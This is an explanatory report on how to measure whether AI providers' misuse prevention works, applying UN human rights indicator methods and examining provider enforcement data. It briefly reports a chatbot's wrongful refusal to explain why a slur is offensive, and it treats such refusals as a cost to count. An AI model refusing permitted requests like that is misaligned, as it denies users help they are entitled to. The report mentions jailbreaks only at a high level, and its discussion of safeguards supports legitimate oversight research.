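# Measuring whether misuse prevention for deployed AI works

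## What misuse prevention is and why it is hard to measure

Misuse prevention is an AI company's efforts to stop its customers from using its service to harm other people. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude publish lists of forbidden uses, train their models to refuse certain requests, and look for suspicious accounts and close them. This costs money and sometimes gets in the way of customers who mean no harm. It is difficult to establish whether these measures reduce harm, and by how much, because a company can easily count what it blocks but can rarely see what would have happened without the block.

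### Three customers

Misuse means a customer using an AI service to harm others or violate their rights. The customer can be a person, a business or a government body, and the problem differs for each.

A scammer might pay for a chatbot subscription, ask for text messages in the style of a bank's fraud department, and send them to several thousand strangers. The provider has his email address and card number, but he may have stolen both. The request itself may look ordinary, because banks write such messages too.

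A software firm could use the same provider's model to write spyware, a program that hides on a phone and copies its owner's messages to someone else. The provider can identify the firm from its contract and invoices, but the spying happens only when the firm's customers install the program.

Suppose a state security agency feeds intercepted calls and social media posts into a model to work out which dissidents organised a protest. The provider may know exactly who the customer is. The agency will probably regard the work as its lawful job, and its country's courts may agree. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, lists attempts by authoritarian regimes to "coerce critics" and "surveil communities" among the uses the company tries to disrupt.

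*Business Model Red Flags*, a guide from the business and human rights non-profit Shift, distinguishes sales to a known customer who is likely to do harm, or to resell to someone who will, from sales to the general public, a minority of whom will foreseeably misuse the product. The spyware firm and the security agency are known customers, while the scammer belongs to the general public. A provider can question a known customer beforehand and write conditions into the contract, but with millions of subscribers it has to rely mostly on automatic checks.

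Even a provider that knows who its customer is may not know what the customer does with its service. Shift describes 2025 media investigations alleging that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing and processing large volumes of intercepted Palestinian communications on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft said it had not known about this. After a review, it concluded that some of the use broke its terms and switched off specific cloud and AI services for the unit.

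The definition excludes some related problems. A chatbot that gives an honest user bad medical advice has failed, but nobody has misused it. Theft of the model itself is a computer security problem. Misuse also differs from breaking the provider's rules, because a customer can break a rule without hurting anyone, and a government contract can permit a use that violates people's rights. Even an accurate count of rule violations would therefore differ a little from a count of misuse.

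### From a written rule to a harm

Several steps separate a usage policy from preventing harm. A policy that forbids fraud stops very few fraudsters by itself, so the provider has to turn it into a requirement that its systems and staff must meet. The AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, recommends this in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. For example, a rule that users may not carry out malicious cyber attacks becomes a requirement that safeguards must prevent them from doing so. The Institute also recommends that the company state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. Evaluators can test whether safeguards meet such a requirement, but they can't test a prohibition this way because it still holds however many people ignore it.

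Next, the provider checks who is asking for access. It may ask for a phone number or proof of identity, and may ask a business what it wants the model for. Once a customer has access, the model may refuse a request because it was trained to, or a filter (a separate program that scans requests and answers) may block it. Monitoring looks across many conversations for patterns that a single request would not reveal, such as two thousand near-identical fake bank warnings. If the provider's staff or software conclude that the account belongs to a scammer, they ban it. The final outcome is whether the pensioner transfers her money, and she may well do so before the ban.

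The AI Security Institute sorts safeguards into three classes. Access safeguards keep dangerous people out of the system. System safeguards, such as refusals and filters, stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. They are necessary because users keep finding new jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model gives an answer it should refuse. On these definitions, a ban is an access safeguard applied after the user has already had access. Monitoring serves several purposes, including identifying users to ban and finding where a filter has stopped working.

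*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which sets out the Institute's full approach, defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions. For judging a whole company, it is more useful to count anything a provider does to stop misuse, including phoning a customer about a strange order. For the spyware firm and the security agency, that phone call may matter more than any filter.

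### What the United Nations asks of companies and states

The main international standard on what a company owes to the people its customers harm is the UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which its Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles create no new obligations in international law, but they set an expectation for every business, whatever its size or sector.

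Under Principle 13, a company should avoid causing or contributing to harm through its own activities. It should also try to prevent harm that a business relationship links directly to its products, even if it did not contribute to that harm. How it should respond to such harm depends partly on its leverage, meaning its ability to change the behaviour of whoever is doing the harm. It should use any leverage it has, or try to gain some if it has none. If it can't, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account the harm that doing so might cause.

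B-Tech, a project of the UN human rights office (OHCHR), applies these ideas to technology companies. B-Tech's *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) advises companies to consider a wide range of ways people might use a product, to deal first with the most serious, widespread or lasting harms, and to consult outside stakeholders. According to B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), a company can contribute to a harm that a third party commits with its product, and is responsible for how it designs, promotes and licenses the product as well as for selling it. By July 2026 the project was preparing a more detailed guide for individual products, according to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board*.

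*A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025), from BSR, a non-profit that advises companies, gives examples of how a company can cause, contribute to or be directly linked to harm from generative AI. In its account, a private security company causes harm if it builds a surveillance tool and uses it against political dissidents. If a developer offers a general-purpose chatbot with robust protections, and bad actors jailbreak it to run disinformation campaigns, the developer is only directly linked to the harm. Contribution lies between these. For instance, a company contributes if it customises a product in a way that makes misuse more likely, and it may contribute if it should have known about a harm and did nothing.

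Whether a company's safeguards are "robust" can affect its responsibility for a harm. BSR's flowchart for sorting such cases includes the question of whether the company's efforts to prevent the harm were of sufficient quality. If they weren't, the company is considered to be contributing to the harm rather than just linked to it. Shift reasons similarly about products for the general public: a company that is or should be aware of a risk, and does not adapt the product or otherwise try to reduce it, may be contributing to what its customers do. BSR holds that a company that contributes should help provide remedy to the victims, while it asks a company that is only linked to use its leverage. A provider therefore needs some idea of how well its safeguards work to determine which of these responsibilities it has.

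Under the Guiding Principles, a company cannot make up for failing to respect rights by promoting them elsewhere, so a provider cannot excuse the scams by pointing to the students it has helped. But safeguards can restrict rights too. BSR gives the example of a chatbot that refuses to explain why a racial slur is offensive because the question contains the slur. Blocking a legitimate request in this way is called a wrongful refusal, and any assessment of what prevention achieves should count such refusals.

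States have a different duty under Principle 1. They must protect people on their territory from abuse by others, including businesses, through laws, investigation, punishment and redress. A company's responsibility exists whether or not the state fulfills this duty. When a security agency uses a commercial model to track dissidents, the state must answer for violating rights it has bound itself to respect, and the provider must answer for what it did or failed to do with its leverage.

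The UN human rights office addressed states' responsibilities in a report of 18 June 2026. According to CADE's summary, *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, states are directly responsible for AI that they use in policing, border control, welfare or the military, and must also regulate the companies that build and supply it. The report also recommends that states refrain from high-risk uses whose dangers they cannot effectively reduce, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The office also wants independent audits and monitoring of AI systems in real use, which would produce some of the evidence that companies lack. OHCHR B-Tech's guide for lawmakers, *UNGPs Compass for tech regulation*, advises them to check whether existing laws work in practice before adding new ones.

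### Principle 20

Companies could apply all of this more easily if they knew whether their prevention worked. Under Principle 20, they should "track the effectiveness of their response" to human rights harms, using both numbers and qualitative evidence, and drawing on feedback from inside and outside the company, including from the people affected. The United Nations suggests surveys, audits and complaint channels for this. Under Principle 21, what a company publishes should be enough for others to judge whether its response was adequate.

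In 2022, the United Nations human rights office found too little detailed public information about how technology companies conducted these checks, which made it difficult to assess whether the checks worked. Confident claims are easier to find than such detail. For example, UN Global Compact's *Risks and opportunities from emerging technologies for human rights* credits an unnamed multinational's approach to AI with "reduced misuse incidents", but doesn't give a figure, the period covered or who counted the incidents.

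Principle 20 calls for "appropriate" indicators but doesn't specify which ones those are. Human rights specialists sort indicators into structural, process and outcome indicators, which cover commitments, efforts and results respectively. All three kinds need construct validity, the social science term for how well a number tracks what it is said to measure. A precise bathroom scale has high construct validity for weight but low construct validity for health. Similarly, a provider's count of banned accounts may be accurate and still be a poor measure of safety. The AI Security Institute has asked a closely related question about its own field, namely which metrics should measure how well safeguards work and what level on them is good enough for a given risk.

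### Why the numbers go wrong

Misuse prevention is hard to measure because prevented harm leaves no record. When a filter blocks a request for a fake bank message, the provider's log shows only a blocked request. The log looks the same whether the user was a scammer who gave up, a scammer who then wrote the message himself, or a bank employee preparing a training course. Measuring what the filter achieved would require comparing what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the filter. Nobody can observe that directly. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because a would-be scammer who hears about an identity check and never signs up doesn't produce even a blocked request.

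Misusers also hide. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts that had been promoting pro-Kremlin content. The company claimed that the users had hidden behind VPNs, which conceal where a connection comes from (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Shift relays a scenario in which a business sets up a shell company to hide its sales of surveillance technology to repressive governments.

Hiding makes two quantities hard to know. Prevalence is the share of all use that is misuse, whether or not the provider notices it. The detection rate is the share of actual misuse that the provider finds. If every account it bans really was misusing the service, then

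accounts banned = all accounts × prevalence × detection rate.

The provider knows how many accounts it has and how many it bans, but not how many accounts misuse the service or what share of those it catches. Suppose it has ten million accounts and bans 5,000. If 10,000 accounts were misusing the service, prevalence was 0.1 per cent and the provider caught half of them. If 500,000 were, prevalence was 5 per cent and it caught one in a hundred. If the number of bans doubles next year, misuse may have doubled, detection may have become twice as good, or there may have been some combination of the two. Some bans also hit innocent customers, so the number of misusers caught is itself a little uncertain.

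Most of the harm happens outside the provider's view. The scammer's victims lose money, the spyware runs on someone's phone, and the police arrest the dissident at home. These people may not be customers of the AI company or know that its model was involved, so they are unlikely to use its complaint channel. That makes the outside feedback in Principle 20 much harder to collect than it would be for a factory with neighbours.

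The provider may also see only a small part of a misuser's activity. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Much of what the centre published appears to have been original work by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators' conversations with ChatGPT would not include that work or show whether anyone believed what the centre published.

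Finally, a blocked user may switch to another provider, or to a model that can be run privately on their own computer. This is called displacement. Suppose a provider blocks a hundred scammers, of whom thirty give up and seventy continue with a rival's chatbot. The provider can truthfully report that it stopped a hundred scammers, even though only thirty have quit. If the rival's chatbot is poor enough to halve what the seventy can do, the overall effect is equivalent to removing sixty-five scammers.

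The amount of displacement depends on who else is willing to supply. Shift describes how the drug company Pfizer restricted sales in 2016 to keep American prisons from using its products in lethal injections. After that, every manufacturer with federal approval for a potential execution drug had reportedly blocked such sales. AI providers cannot close the market in the same way, because people who have already downloaded a model can keep using it without permission.

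## How human rights indicators separate commitments, efforts and results

The United Nations has faced a similar difficulty in judging how governments treat people. Governments that torture prisoners do not publish how many, and when a government stops, there is no record of the people it would otherwise have tortured. *Human Rights Indicators* (2012), a guide from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), sets out a way to judge states despite these gaps. The UN committees that monitor the main human rights treaties had endorsed the underlying method in June 2008, according to OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2011).

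OHCHR defines "indicator" broadly, as any specific information about a condition, event, activity or outcome that relates to human rights standards and helps assess how far a state has put them into practice. Examples include the number of recorded arbitrary executions and whether a state has ratified a treaty. OHCHR prefers facts that others can check to opinions, such as a panel's rating of press freedom, though it finds some use for both.

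### Conduct and result

The method rests on a legal distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result. An obligation of conduct requires a state to take action reasonably calculated to secure a right, such as adopting and carrying out a plan to reduce deaths in childbirth. An obligation of result requires it to reach a specific target, such as a fall in those deaths. A state can meet one and miss the other. A sound plan might fail because of an epidemic, or deaths might fall because families became richer, even though the state never carried out its plan.

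Monitors used to look mainly at results. For rights such as freedom from torture they counted violations, and for rights such as health they tracked figures like infant mortality. OHCHR objects that this neglects states' conduct, which they also made commitments about when they ratified the treaties. Results also give reformers little guidance, because the number of arbitrary detentions in a country, for example, shows how large the problem is but not why the authorities keep detaining people.

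### From a right to something countable

OHCHR begins by breaking each right into attributes, because a phrase like "the right to life" does not specify what to count. Attributes are a handful of characteristics that together cover what the right requires. OHCHR chose four for the right to life: arbitrary deprivation of life, disappearances, health and nutrition, and the death penalty. It chose five for the right to health, including child mortality and access to health facilities and essential medicines.

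The attributes should be few, usually about four, and should not overlap. They should come from a full reading of the law, so that no part of the right is left out. Someone who starts from the available data instead will tend to measure whatever is already in the database, and may never notice that disappearances are missing from it.

Each attribute then gets structural, process and outcome indicators. Structural indicators measure commitment by checking whether the state has ratified the relevant treaties, passed the laws, set up the institutions and adopted a policy. One of OHCHR's examples is the date a procedure for independent inspection of police cells and prisons came into force, and the procedure's coverage. Coverage matters because a state could have a procedure in force that exempts half its prisons.

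Process indicators measure a state's efforts to turn its commitments into results. Examples include the share of a target population that a public programme reaches and the share of human rights complaints that led to redress. Outcome indicators measure the results for people. Examples include literacy rates, reported cases of torture, and the proportion of victims of miscarriages of justice who received compensation within a reasonable time.

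The same figure can belong to different categories depending on the right. The proportion of people with health insurance is a process indicator for the right to health, because insurance is a means of getting treatment. It is an outcome indicator for the right to social security, because having insurance is part of that right.

### What makes a good process indicator

OHCHR's main rule is that a process indicator should link a commitment to a result, preferably through a relationship supported by theory or some evidence. In one of its examples, the commitment is a national policy on child health and nutrition, the effort is the proportion of schoolchildren who are taught about health and nutrition, and the result is the proportion of children under five who are underweight. The link between the teaching and the result is plausible but loose, because lessons for a nine-year-old will affect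 a two-year-old's weight only if the family changes what it cooks and can afford to do so.

The torture example has a different weakness, which is that its measure of effort is ambiguous. The commitment is a code of conduct for police and prison staff, the effort is the proportion of custodial staff whom the authorities have formally investigated for abuse, and the result is the number of reported cases of torture. If the proportion investigated doubles, the inspectors may have become stricter or the guards more violent. Similarly, an AI provider's count of banned accounts may rise because enforcement improved or because misuse increased. OHCHR accepts even a "loose causality" between its indicators as helpful for monitoring. That standard is reasonable for deciding what to monitor, but too weak to establish that an effort worked.

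A process indicator should also show what the effort produced in physical terms, rather than how much money went into it. OHCHR includes budget allocations among common process indicators, but it warns that spending and results do not reliably rise together. One region can spend less per person than another in the same country and get better results, because institutions and local conditions differ. For a vaccination programme, the proportion of children vaccinated is therefore more informative than the budget. Both are process indicators, and the outcome is child mortality. Similarly, the share of alerts an AI company's staff reviewed within a day is more informative than an announcement that the company has doubled its safety budget, and the number of people harmed is more informative than either.

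Despite these problems, OHCHR keeps process indicators rather than measuring outcomes alone, for two reasons. The first is that outcomes react slowly, because they accumulate the effects of many processes over years. If a government closes its vaccination clinics, coverage falls within months, but life expectancy may take much longer to change. OHCHR compares process indicators to flows and outcome indicators to stocks. The number of people entering and leaving arbitrary detention during a year is a flow, and the number still there on 31 December is a stock. The second reason is that governments are easier to hold accountable for processes. A minister can blame a high death rate on poverty or the weather, but has fewer excuses for inspecting only a tenth of the prisons.

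OHCHR's method requires every attribute of a right to have at least one outcome indicator closely related to people's enjoyment of that right, even where the state only partly controls the result. Infant mortality, for example, depends on parents' education, diet and the environment as well as on clinics. OHCHR keeps it as an indicator because it matters to the right and helps governments decide where to direct their efforts.

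### Where the figures come from

OHCHR discusses four sources of data. Records of individual violations come from victims, witnesses, journalists and human rights groups. Official statistics come from administrative files, sample surveys and censuses. Opinion surveys collect the public's views, and expert assessments are scores that a few specialists give a country.

Records of violations have the closest connection to human rights law, since each entry describes what someone did to someone else. They also tend to miss many abuses, because states hide them and victims have reasons to keep quiet. Fundar, a Mexican research centre, surveyed households about police abuse in Mexico City between November 2003 and October 2004 and found that 94 per cent of it had gone unreported.

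This is why an increase in complaints doesn't necessarily mean an increase in abuse. OHCHR notes that people report more when a campaign tells them about their rights, when filing a complaint becomes easier, when they trust the institution that receives it, or when they might get compensation. Suppose the reporting rate in Mexico City had risen from 6 to 12 per cent. With the same amount of abuse, complaints would have doubled. If abuse had halved at the same time, complaints would have stayed level, and the police's improvement would not have shown up in the complaint figures.

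Administrative records are inexpensive and frequent, and a government can't easily dismiss figures that its own officials collected. But those officials may leave things out or misreport them. One of OHCHR's criteria for choosing indicators is that data collection be independent of whoever is under scrutiny. Official records don't meet this criterion on their own, so OHCHR recommends periodic independent reviews and combining several sources. For instance, surveys of crime victims can show how much police records omit.

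Experts are quick to consult but can be wrong in a consistent direction. OHCHR cites research by DIAL, a Paris research group, which surveyed experts and households about corruption in eight African countries and found that the experts systematically overestimated it compared with what households perceived. For AI, this means that consulting a panel of specialists, even well-informed ones with no stake in the answer, cannot replace asking the people affected.

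### Breaking the figures down by group

National averages can improve while some people's lives get worse. OHCHR recalls that many development organisations assessed North African and Arab countries favourably before the uprisings of 2010 and 2011. These organisations looked at economic growth and steps towards democracy, but took too little account of growing inequality and unfair access to jobs and social services. OHCHR therefore wants data broken down, as far as possible, by the grounds on which human rights law forbids discrimination, including sex, age, ethnicity, religion, disability and political opinion.

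A survey in the northern Philippines shows differences between groups that an average would hide. The country's Commission on Human Rights and its partners asked three indigenous peoples about violations of their land rights, such as encroachment, pollution and displacement. OHCHR reports that 21 per cent of the Bago had experienced them, compared with 36 per cent of the Kankanaey and 57 per cent of the Bugkalot.

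Estimates for smaller groups require more data. If 10 per cent of a random sample of 1,000 people say that the police have monitored them, the margin of error is about two percentage points. If 100 of those people belong to a minority and 10 per cent of them say the same, the margin is about six points, so the true figure for the minority could be anywhere from 4 to 16 per cent. The researchers would have to interview many more members of that minority to get a precise estimate.

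The data can also endanger the people they describe. During the Second World War, several European countries abused their population registers to help the Nazis persecute Jews, Roma and others. In the Netherlands, 73 per cent of the Jewish population died. OHCHR lists several precautions from the researchers Seltzer and Anderson, such as using samples instead of full counts, removing names, and storing sensitive files outside the reach of local courts. It also says people should be free to state their own ethnicity or decline to. If an AI provider compiled a list of persecuted dissidents by ethnicity and location to study whom its customers were harming, a security agency would want to steal it.

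### Comparing countries

OHCHR does not support an overall ranking of countries. Rights have many sides and depend on one another, so there is no generally acceptable way to combine them into one score. For example, there is no accepted way to decide how many extra primary school places would make up for a disappearance. Rights are also absolute standards, so a government that tortures fewer people than its neighbours still violates them. OHCHR intends its indicators mainly for comparing a country with its own past, but it allows comparisons between countries on a few specific matters at a time, such as literacy or reported disappearances.

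In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) give 135 countries scores out of 100, based on government policies on AI, the involvement of civil society, and background conditions such as the rule of law. They found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of the cases where a country had an active policy on one of their topics. The implementation was often modest. Seventy countries had run training courses or workshops, but only 28 had an independent oversight body. Nearly all of this information concerns commitments and efforts. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), who describe the methodology in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, acknowledge that the index does not directly assess whether the policies work or how AI systems affect human rights.

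The index comes closest to measuring the dissident's problem when it penalises governments for deploying AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to rights. The researchers found credible evidence of this in 35 countries. One documented case reduces a country's score by 4 per cent, and four or more reduce it by 10 per cent. Since the researchers record at most one case in each of seven categories, a government that uses AI to track fifty critics could lose the same 4 per cent as one that tracks fifty thousand. The 35 countries include Canada and Germany as well as Belarus and Myanmar, and Adams and colleagues accept that misuse may be easier to detect in more transparent countries. The index does not cover the conduct of AI companies.

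### A security agency that tracks dissidents

A provider can apply OHCHR's method to a single kind of misuse, such as a state security agency using a commercial AI model to work out who organised a protest. This misuse puts several rights at risk, including privacy, free expression, peaceful assembly and liberty. To find out whether its prevention works, the provider can divide the problem into the agency's access to the service, what the agency does with it, what happens to the people the agency targets, and whether those people obtain any remedy. The indicators below are illustrations and do not come from OHCHR.

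| Attribute | Structural indicator (commitment) | Process indicator (effort) | Outcome indicator (result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Date on which a rule requiring human rights review of security customers took effect, and whether it covers resellers | Share of security customers whom staff reviewed before giving them access | Number of agencies with a record of persecuting critics that can use the service |
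| Use | Whether contracts forbid political tracking and let the provider inspect how the customer uses the service | Share of alerts about political tracking that staff reviewed within a day | Number of people whom agencies tracked through the service because of their politics |
| Harm to those targeted | Whether a written procedure says who can suspend an agency, and on what evidence | Median number of days from a credible report of persecution to restriction of the agency's access | Number of people whom agencies detained, attacked or drove into exile with the help of the service, by group |
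| Remedy | Whether people who are not customers can complain, and in which languages | Share of such complaints that received a reasoned decision within 30 days | Share of those harmed who obtained release, compensation or deletion of their data |

The outcome for access is a result only in a limited sense, because a change in a provider's customer list does not by itself make anyone safer. It is still useful as an early sign, since an agency without access cannot misuse the service. A dissident would recognise only the outcomes for harm and remedy as results.

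The process indicators look sensible, so it is worth asking what could improve each one while the outcome stayed the same or got worse.

A provider could review every new customer that is a security agency and approve them all. Its review rate would be perfect, but the reviews would have no effect. Publishing the share of applications it refused would help a little, although that share also depends on who applies. An agency might buy access through a reseller or have another ministry sign the contract, in which case it would never appear among the security customers. If a refused agency goes to a competitor, even the outcome in the customer review row improves while the dissidents are no better off. The provider would need the row on harm to notice this displacement, and filling in that row would require information from outside its own business.

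The share of alerts reviewed is a good measure of whether the review team is keeping up with its work, but it doesn't show whether the team is finding misuse. An agency looking for dissidents can ask a model to translate ten thousand social media posts and then summarize who is in contact with whom, without saying why. A market research firm might make much the same requests. If the agency's requests produce no alerts, the provider can review all its alerts within an hour and miss the tracking entirely. The provider can also miss misuse if it has agreed not to look at the customer's data.

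Speed of suspension fails as an indicator for another reason. An agency may need the service for only an afternoon to turn intercepted calls into a list of names, and it keeps the list after the provider cuts it off. Reports of persecution may arrive months later, because the people who could make them are in prison or in hiding. A provider that acts within a day of such a report deserves some credit and might protect people who would have been on the next list, but it may protect nobody on the first. The indicator would be more useful if the provider also published the delay between the misuse and the report, when known.

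Complaints have the weakest link to results, because few targets will know that the provider's model was involved. Those who suspect it may fear that the agency will find out if they complain. Even a provider that answers promptly and admits fault cannot free someone from detention, though it can delete data, pay compensation or hand evidence to a lawyer.

When Philip Alston was the UN's expert on unlawful killings, he sorted governments' replies to his enquiries into five classes. The best replies addressed the allegations and substantially clarified the facts. The lower classes were incomplete replies, denials without adequate support, bare acknowledgements that the letter had arrived, and silence. A provider that reports how many complaints it has "responded to" could use the same scale to distinguish automatic emails from substantive answers.

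The provider could complete the structural column in an afternoon and most of the process column from its own records. In the outcome column, it could estimate access and sometimes part of use, but it would have to leave most of the rest blank. The blanks are still useful. Because OHCHR requires an outcome indicator for every attribute, the provider must show that it does not know how many people its customers have harmed, so that readers do not mistake the speed of its reviews for a measure of that harm.

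### What changes when the subject is a company

OHCHR designed its method for states, and AI providers differ from states most in whom they can survey. A state can draw a random sample from everyone on its territory. That sample will include people whom the police beat and who never complained, which is how the researchers in Mexico City could estimate what the complaints had missed. A provider's closest equivalent to a population register is its list of accounts. That list includes the security agency but none of the dissidents it targets, so even a very large survey of customers would not reach them.

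Small numbers also make a provider's results hard to interpret. A country has millions of inhabitants, and its infant mortality rate is fairly stable from year to year. A provider may have a few dozen security customers, of whom perhaps three persecute people. If it learns of no detentions one year and four the next, the change could come from a political crisis, a diligent journalist or chance. Investigating each case is therefore more useful than plotting a trend.

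Responsibility is harder to assign as well. A state commands its police, whereas a provider supplies one tool to an agency that also has informers and phone taps. The provider's responsibility to use its leverage over such a customer resembles an obligation of conduct more than one of result. A provider could reasonably argue that nobody should judge it by the number of dissidents in prison, but that number is still relevant. OHCHR counts infant mortality even though governments don't wholly control it.

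Some parts of the method need little change. The provider can still start from the rights at stake, require an outcome indicator for every attribute, prefer completed reviews to budgets as indicators, and ask which groups bear the harm. Its logs, like a state's administrative records, are quick and inexpensive to collect but need to be checked by someone independent.

The provider lacks a substitute for the household survey. Arrest records kept by human rights groups and interviews in exile communities could supply part of one, though people who managed to leave may differ from those who did not. If a group has the dates of fifty arrests, the provider could check whether the agency's use of the service rose shortly before them. A rise would help investigators decide where to look, but it would not prove that the model led the police to anyone.

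### Doubts about the whole exercise

Scholars have criticised human rights indicators for more than missing data. Merry (2011), in *Measuring the World*, describes how quickly indicators have multiplied and how institutions have come to rely on simplified numbers for complicated things. The table above is open to this criticism. "Number of people detained" counts a night in a police station the same as ten years in a labour camp. Adding the length of detention would separate the two, but would still leave out the conditions and other differences.

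OHCHR would largely agree. It describes indicators as tools for approximating reality and says that they cannot replace qualitative and judicial assessment. That reply is convincing where such an assessment takes place, as when a UN committee reads a government's statistics alongside reports from human rights groups and then questions its officials. A company that publishes similar figures on its website faces no such committee, and many readers will see only the figures.

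Rosga and Satterthwaite (2009) raise a more political objection in *The Trust in Indicators*. They warn that compliance indicators tend to close off participation and democratic contestation unless their designers take care to prevent it. This could happen with an AI provider. If a company and its critics agree to measure success by the share of alerts reviewed, an exile group that wants to argue about whether the agency should be a customer at all may find that the discussion has moved on to whether reviewing 94 per cent is enough.

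But indicators may also help the public put pressure on governments, as Rosga and Satterthwaite suggested in *Measuring Human Rights* (2012). Residents of the Seven Towers, a group of social housing blocks in north Belfast, did this with help from a local organisation. They monitored six indicators of their right to adequate housing, including the percentage of flats with damp and of landings cleared of pigeon waste, and collected the figures door to door. They also asked how many residents were dissatisfied with their involvement in the housing authority's decisions. According to OHCHR, the monitoring, together with press attention and freedom of information requests, brought small but important improvements.

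The residents had advantages that dissidents lack. They knew who their landlord was, could knock on every door, and were unlikely to be arrested for gathering information. But the example suggests that much depends on who chooses the indicators and who collects the data. Infantino, writing about international organisations, argues that human rights indicators differ greatly and do not all pose the same problems. A provider could let exile groups and digital rights organisations choose some of the rows in its table, and publish the figures even when they are embarrassing. That would partly answer Rosga and Satterthwaite's objection, but would do little to answer Merry's.

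De Felice's *Challenges and opportunities in the production of business and human rights indicators* (2015) identifies normative, methodological, practical and political obstacles to good measurement for companies in general. According to a summary of his work in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Commentary analyses challenges of measuring corporate respect for human rights*, he reviewed more than 80 initiatives, and the two main challenges are validity and emancipation. Emancipation presumably concerns whether a measure strengthens the people whose rights are at stake. A valid measure may not do this. For example, an accurate count of persecuted dissidents would not strengthen them if only the provider's lawyers ever saw it.

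De Felice nevertheless sees enormous potential in most of these initiatives. Addo, in *Business and human rights indicators*, argues that valid and reliable indicators could track a company's progress over time, give early warning and make specific abuses visible. For AI misuse, early warning is probably the most realistic of these benefits, because process indicators change quickly and providers already have the data. For example, a sudden fall in the share of security customers reviewed before getting access would be a reason to worry, whatever the true number of victims.

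Making abuses visible is harder, and existing tools for companies are often designed for something else. The questions and indicators in the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Human rights indicators for business* are designed to identify how much due diligence a company has in place, meaning its procedures for finding and dealing with the harm it may cause. A provider could use them to fill in much of the left and middle of the dissident table, but for the right-hand side it would need evidence from people who have probably never had an account with it.

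## What companies' own enforcement figures show

A provider trying to fill in the dissident table would start with its own records, and the large AI companies already publish part of theirs. They describe selected cases in detail and give totals for bans, appeals and reports to the authorities, but only for misuse they noticed.

### Selected cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training another model on answers from Claude, Anthropic's model.

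In one case, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked 42 European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of them and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. They also built a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement by name.

In its cyber cases, Anthropic tries to judge uplift, meaning how much more harm the attacker did with AI than they could have done without it, by looking at speed, scale and depth. It concludes that a campaign like the hacktivist's would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about one case, and Anthropic does not quantify the uplift.

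A case like this shows that a kind of misuse happens and roughly how, and it can also show what a safeguard did in one instance. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator was using Claude to produce propaganda for a radio station, and asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the story to anonymous sources instead. The refusal may have protected the people the operator wanted to name, but the propaganda continued until Anthropic removed the account.

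Selected cases can't establish how common misuse is or whether it is growing. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A collection chosen this way would look alarming even in a year when misuse fell. The collection also can't show how often prevention succeeds, because it includes only operations that Anthropic has shut down.

In a more statistical study from June 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed, and the observed or potential impact. They added these rather than multiplying them so that an account would still get a score above zero if one was missing, as when someone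 has built working malware but has no known victim. The score measures how worried a defender should be, and Guru and colleagues point out that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

Anthropic's summary, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports that 33 per cent of the accounts were medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56 per cent in the second. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI is making attackers more dangerous. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

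Better detection could in principle explain the entire rise in the higher-risk share of bans. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers use the service in each half-year. If the provider catches a fifth of each group, it bans 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts, so 33 per cent of its bans are higher-risk. If it then improves its detection of the higher-risk group and catches half of them, it bans 200 low-risk and 250 higher-risk accounts. The higher-risk share rises to 56 per cent, although the attackers haven't changed.

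Guru and colleagues have another reason to think the change is real. Attackers increasingly asked for help with work inside a network they had already entered, such as listing its user accounts, and asked less for help with phishing. But this evidence comes from the same 832 accounts, so the same doubt applies. The researchers had also picked those accounts because they contained enough detail to classify, and someone who runs a whole attack through Claude leaves more detail than someone who asks only a few questions.

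The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models. The most capable attackers may use another provider or an open model to avoid being watched, so Anthropic's data may understate what they are doing.

### Rating influence campaigns

Companies usually cannot see what happens after a misuser gets an answer. Influence campaigns are a partial exception because they have to publish something. Both OpenAI and Anthropic rate these campaigns on the Brookings Institution's six-category Breakout Scale. Anthropic describes Category 1 as content that stays within one community on one platform. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes Category 2 as activity on several platforms without significant spread to real communities. Anthropic put the Central African radio operation in Category 4 because a station broadcast the material daily and local news outlets carried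 it. Category 6 is for campaigns that provoke a policy response or other concrete action, or that call for violence.

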